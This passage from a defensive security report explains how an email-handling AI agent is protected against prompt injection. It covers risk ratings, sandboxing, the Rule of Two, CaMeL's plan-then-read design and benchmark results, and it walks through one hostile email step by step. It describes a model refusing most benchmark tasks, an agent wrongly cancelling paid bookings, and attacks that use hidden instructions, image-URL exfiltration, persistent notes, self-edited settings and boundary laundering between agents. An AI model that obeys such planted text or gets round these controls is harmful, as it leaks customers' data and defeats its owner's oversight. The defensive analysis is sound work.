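| Sandbox, permitted recipients only, and cleaned output | High | Low | 3 (moderate) |

The sandbox blocks the command that contacts an outside server, but the risk stays at 9 because OpenClaw's message tool runs outside the sandbox. The agent can still email the data or put it in an image address that Telegram loads. To prevent both, the developer has to restrict whom the agent can email, and also remove or rewrite web addresses that could carry data. The rating for manipulation stays high throughout because the agent's job is to read customers' emails.

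The drop to 3 depends on who is on the list of permitted recipients. A support agent has to answer customers, so the list has to include them all. This attacker is a customer, so the agent can still reply to them with someone else's bookings. The lookup described for the web shop avoids this problem by limiting what the agent can read for each sender.

The scores are also rough because they come from expert judgement on three-step scales, so a 9 doesn't mean three times the risk of a 3. Van hamme and colleagues add that the method may underestimate the risk when several moderate paths exist side by side. The method is best for comparing controls, and here it shows that a sandbox alone would leave the developer exposed.

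MATRA also covers accidents. In one example, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent leaves out the word "unpaid" when it writes the database command, and the platform cancels bookings that customers have paid for. The analysis rates this risk at 6, and giving the agent read-only access to the database lowers it to 3. The developer then has to make such changes without the agent, or review each one before the database saves it.

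### What other analyses of OpenClaw capture

OpenClaw's own threat model follows MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and sorts threats by stage of attack, such as finding the agent, getting in, running something and staying there. Stages without a control are therefore easy to spot. For example, the model lists no specific defence against strangers who send test messages to find out which accounts an agent runs. MATRA starts from an owner's losses, so it would include such probing only as a step towards one of those losses.

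*OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) uses MAESTRO, a framework that divides an agent system into seven layers, and ties most threats to files in OpenClaw's source code. In the layer covering testing and monitoring, Huang found that nothing detected unusual behaviour while the agent runs, and that an intruder could alter OpenClaw's local logs. A list of attack stages can easily miss such gaps. Owners should check the controls he lists against their own installation. He describes separate sessions as the default, for example, which doesn't match OpenClaw's documentation.

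Drawing attack trees by hand becomes impractical when many agents work together. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) generates the attack paths automatically from a description of the agents, their connections and their known weaknesses, and applies this method to an automated email responder. The program can combine weaknesses that a person would consider separately, but only if someone has entered them.

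A freelancer with one agent can start from her losses, as MATRA does, and then use the other two analyses as checklists.

### From assumptions to permissions

If the attacker chooses the model's output, the harm in a run depends on what that run can read, what it can change and whom it can write to. Data leaks only if the same run can read it and send it somewhere the attacker can see.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule of thumb. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

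- A: it processes input that an attacker could have written.
- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision, which normally means a person approves its actions. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the contents of the inbox. The owner can remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, B by giving it no private data, or C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft.

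Removing A this way is the weakest of the three options, because a trusted sender's mailbox can be hijacked and a friend can forward a stranger's text. Saved notes can also defeat the rule. If a session with A and C saves a note and a later session with B and C reads it, the later session has all three properties, even though each session seemed to comply.

The freelancer can divide her agent's work into three kinds of run, each with a different pair of properties.

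| Run | Reads | Changes | Sends | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | One incoming email and its attachments | Nothing | A plain-text summary to the freelancer | A, B |
| Customer chat | One customer's messages and order status, and the public price list | Adds requests to a list that she reviews | Replies in the same chat | A, C |
| Her own tasks | Her own files and her address list | Her files, through commands in a sandbox | Files she has approved, to addresses on her list | B, C |

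The customer chat also covers the client's Slack workspace, where the agent can see only that client's orders. The chat gives the agent a little private data, but only about the customer it is talking to. A small program looks up the order status using the account the gateway has identified, so the model can't retrieve anyone else's.

The third kind of run needs care because her disk is full of customers' attachments. She keeps them in a folder that the sandbox can't read, under file names she chose. A separate program can send one of these files by name without the model opening it. If she wants to know what an old brief says, the mail reader can summarise it.

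### When the model can edit its own settings

These limits fail if the model can change them, as the configuration flaw described earlier, GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, would have allowed.

In version 2026.4.23, OpenClaw's maintainers replaced their incomplete list of protected settings with a short list of permitted ones. The OSV record describes the model as "not a trusted principal", which means a request from the model doesn't carry the owner's authority, even if the owner started the run.

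Some of the permitted settings still affect the prompt, the choice of model and whether the agent waits for a mention in group chats. An attacker who controls the model might use them to leave a lasting instruction or switch to a weaker model. OpenClaw therefore advises owners to remove the configuration tool from any agent that handles untrusted content, along with the tools for scheduling jobs and for starting or writing to other sessions. In the freelancer's design, none of the three kinds of run has these tools.

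### CaMeL: planning before reading

The freelancer's design separates runs by what they may read. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, makes a similar separation within a single task. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. One model sees the user's request but no outside content, and writes a short program. A second model reads the outside content but has no tools. For "Summarise Maria's latest email and send me the summary", the program might look like this:

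```
mail    = latest_email(sender="maria@hartleyfoods.example")
summary = reading_model("Summarise this email", mail)
send_message(recipient=OWNER, text=summary)
```

Hidden instructions in the email can distort the summary, but they can't add a fourth line to the program. They could still affect a value that the program takes from the email, such as a delivery address. CaMeL therefore tracks the sources each value depends on and can apply a rule before each tool call. For example, a rule could prevent a customer's files from being sent to an address taken from an email.

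*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, at comparable task performance. Later tests confirmed the security but found a larger drop in task performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. The developers of a competing system adapted CaMeL for this test, so CaMeL may be capable of better results.

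Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. On average across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. In all the remaining successes, one agent read hostile text as data, then included it in a request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as an instruction from its user. The researchers call this boundary laundering. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and no attack succeeded against it.

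The table shows the share of ordinary tasks each model completed.

| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, excluding refused tasks | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks, possibly because the benchmark looked like an attack, so its figures cover only the other 45. The stronger models lost much less than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, probably because they write better programs.

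The benchmark is less informative about CaMeL's benefit for those models. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but the attacks were fixed, and PIGuard's results show that a perfect score on fixed attacks can mean little. CaMeL's advantage is that its protection doesn't depend on the wording of an attack. However, the software must be correct, and the current version can miss some cases in which untrusted text influences a value indirectly.

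Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw the data. An ordinary agent can add a step if an email requires one, but a CaMeL agent can only follow the paths already in its program. This is a bigger problem for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to them by having the model write loops and branches into the plan in advance. An attacker who controls what is on the screen may be able to choose which branch the agent takes, but not add a new one.

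### Do these limits make the agent useless?

Someone who installs an agent to deal with her inbox may fairly object that the freelancer's version only summarises each email and leaves the decision to her. The figures for CaMeL show that the loss of usefulness can be large.

But the requests she would miss most are also the most dangerous. Ma and colleagues sorted user requests by how much they left open, and found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user told the agent to do whatever the content said than when the user specified the action. A planner like CaMeL's can't turn an open request like "Do what Maria's email asks" into a program without reading the email. A specific request like "Send Maria the proofs" would still work almost as well under either design.

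The usual compromise is to have the agent prepare an action and a person decide whether to approve it, which restores some of the lost tasks. *Bounded Agents* tested a version of this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that the permission system reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved certain blocked actions. A simulated person doesn't get tired or distracted, so the result shows how much work approval can preserve, but not whether real people would catch hostile requests.

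There is reason to doubt that they would. OpenClaw's maintainers rate the remaining risk from manipulated tool requests as high because the defence relies on the user's judgement, and Meta lists blind confirmation among the ways its rule can fail. If the freelancer spots nine out of ten hostile requests, an attacker who gets ten in front of her has a 65% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.9¹⁰), unless the first few make her more careful.

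Approval works better when she sees few requests and can check each one against something the attacker doesn't control. New delivery addresses are rare, and she can confirm one by phoning the customer. If she had to approve every command the agent runs, she would see many requests and have no such way to check them. Meta concedes that approval can be disruptive or ineffective for overnight work. The freelancer's proofs can wait until morning, but a support mailbox with hundreds of messages a day has to rely on limits that don't need anyone's attention.

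### One hostile email, step by step

Suppose someone has taken over Maria's mailbox. They email the freelancer to say that Hartley Foods has a new address for its proofs, and attach a brief. The brief contains hidden instructions for the agent to find other customers' price lists, send them out and save the new address in its notes.

| Control | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SPF, DKIM, DMARC and the stored address | The email comes from Maria's real account and passes | Fails |
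| Injection filter and the model's training | Either may catch the hidden text, but the threat model assumes that neither does | Assumed to fail |
| Mail reader's tools | The model tries to search the disk, but this run has no tool for it | Stops the search |
| No saved notes or scheduled jobs | The model can't store the new address | Stops the delayed attack |
| Plain-text summary | An image address in the summary appears as text and loads nothing | Stops the leak |
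| The freelancer's reading of the summary | It tells her, believably, that Maria's address has changed | Fails |
| Address list | When she asks the agent to send Maria the proofs, it uses the old address | Sends nothing to the new address unless she changes the list |
| Approval of a changed address | The screen shows both addresses and reminds her to phone Maria | Depends on her |

The old address is also unsafe if it belongs to the mailbox that the attacker has taken over, because the attacker then receives Maria's proofs without needing the new address. The claim still holds, because it is only that her files go to her own account. If the freelancer approves the new address without phoning, the attacker gets the proofs there instead. In both cases, the other customers' price lists stay where they are.

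The freelancer could still undo the separation herself by pasting the summary into a run for her own tasks and adding "please sort this out". The agent would then receive the attacker's words as her instruction, in a run that can use her files and execute commands. This is boundary laundering through a person, and software can't reliably detect it. A tester who got her to do this could run a command in the sandbox on her home computer without her approval, which would disprove her claim. She could fix the claim by requiring approval for commands in any run that contains pasted text, but she would have to mark the text as pasted. It would be simpler to add pasted text to her exclusions and type her requests in her own words.
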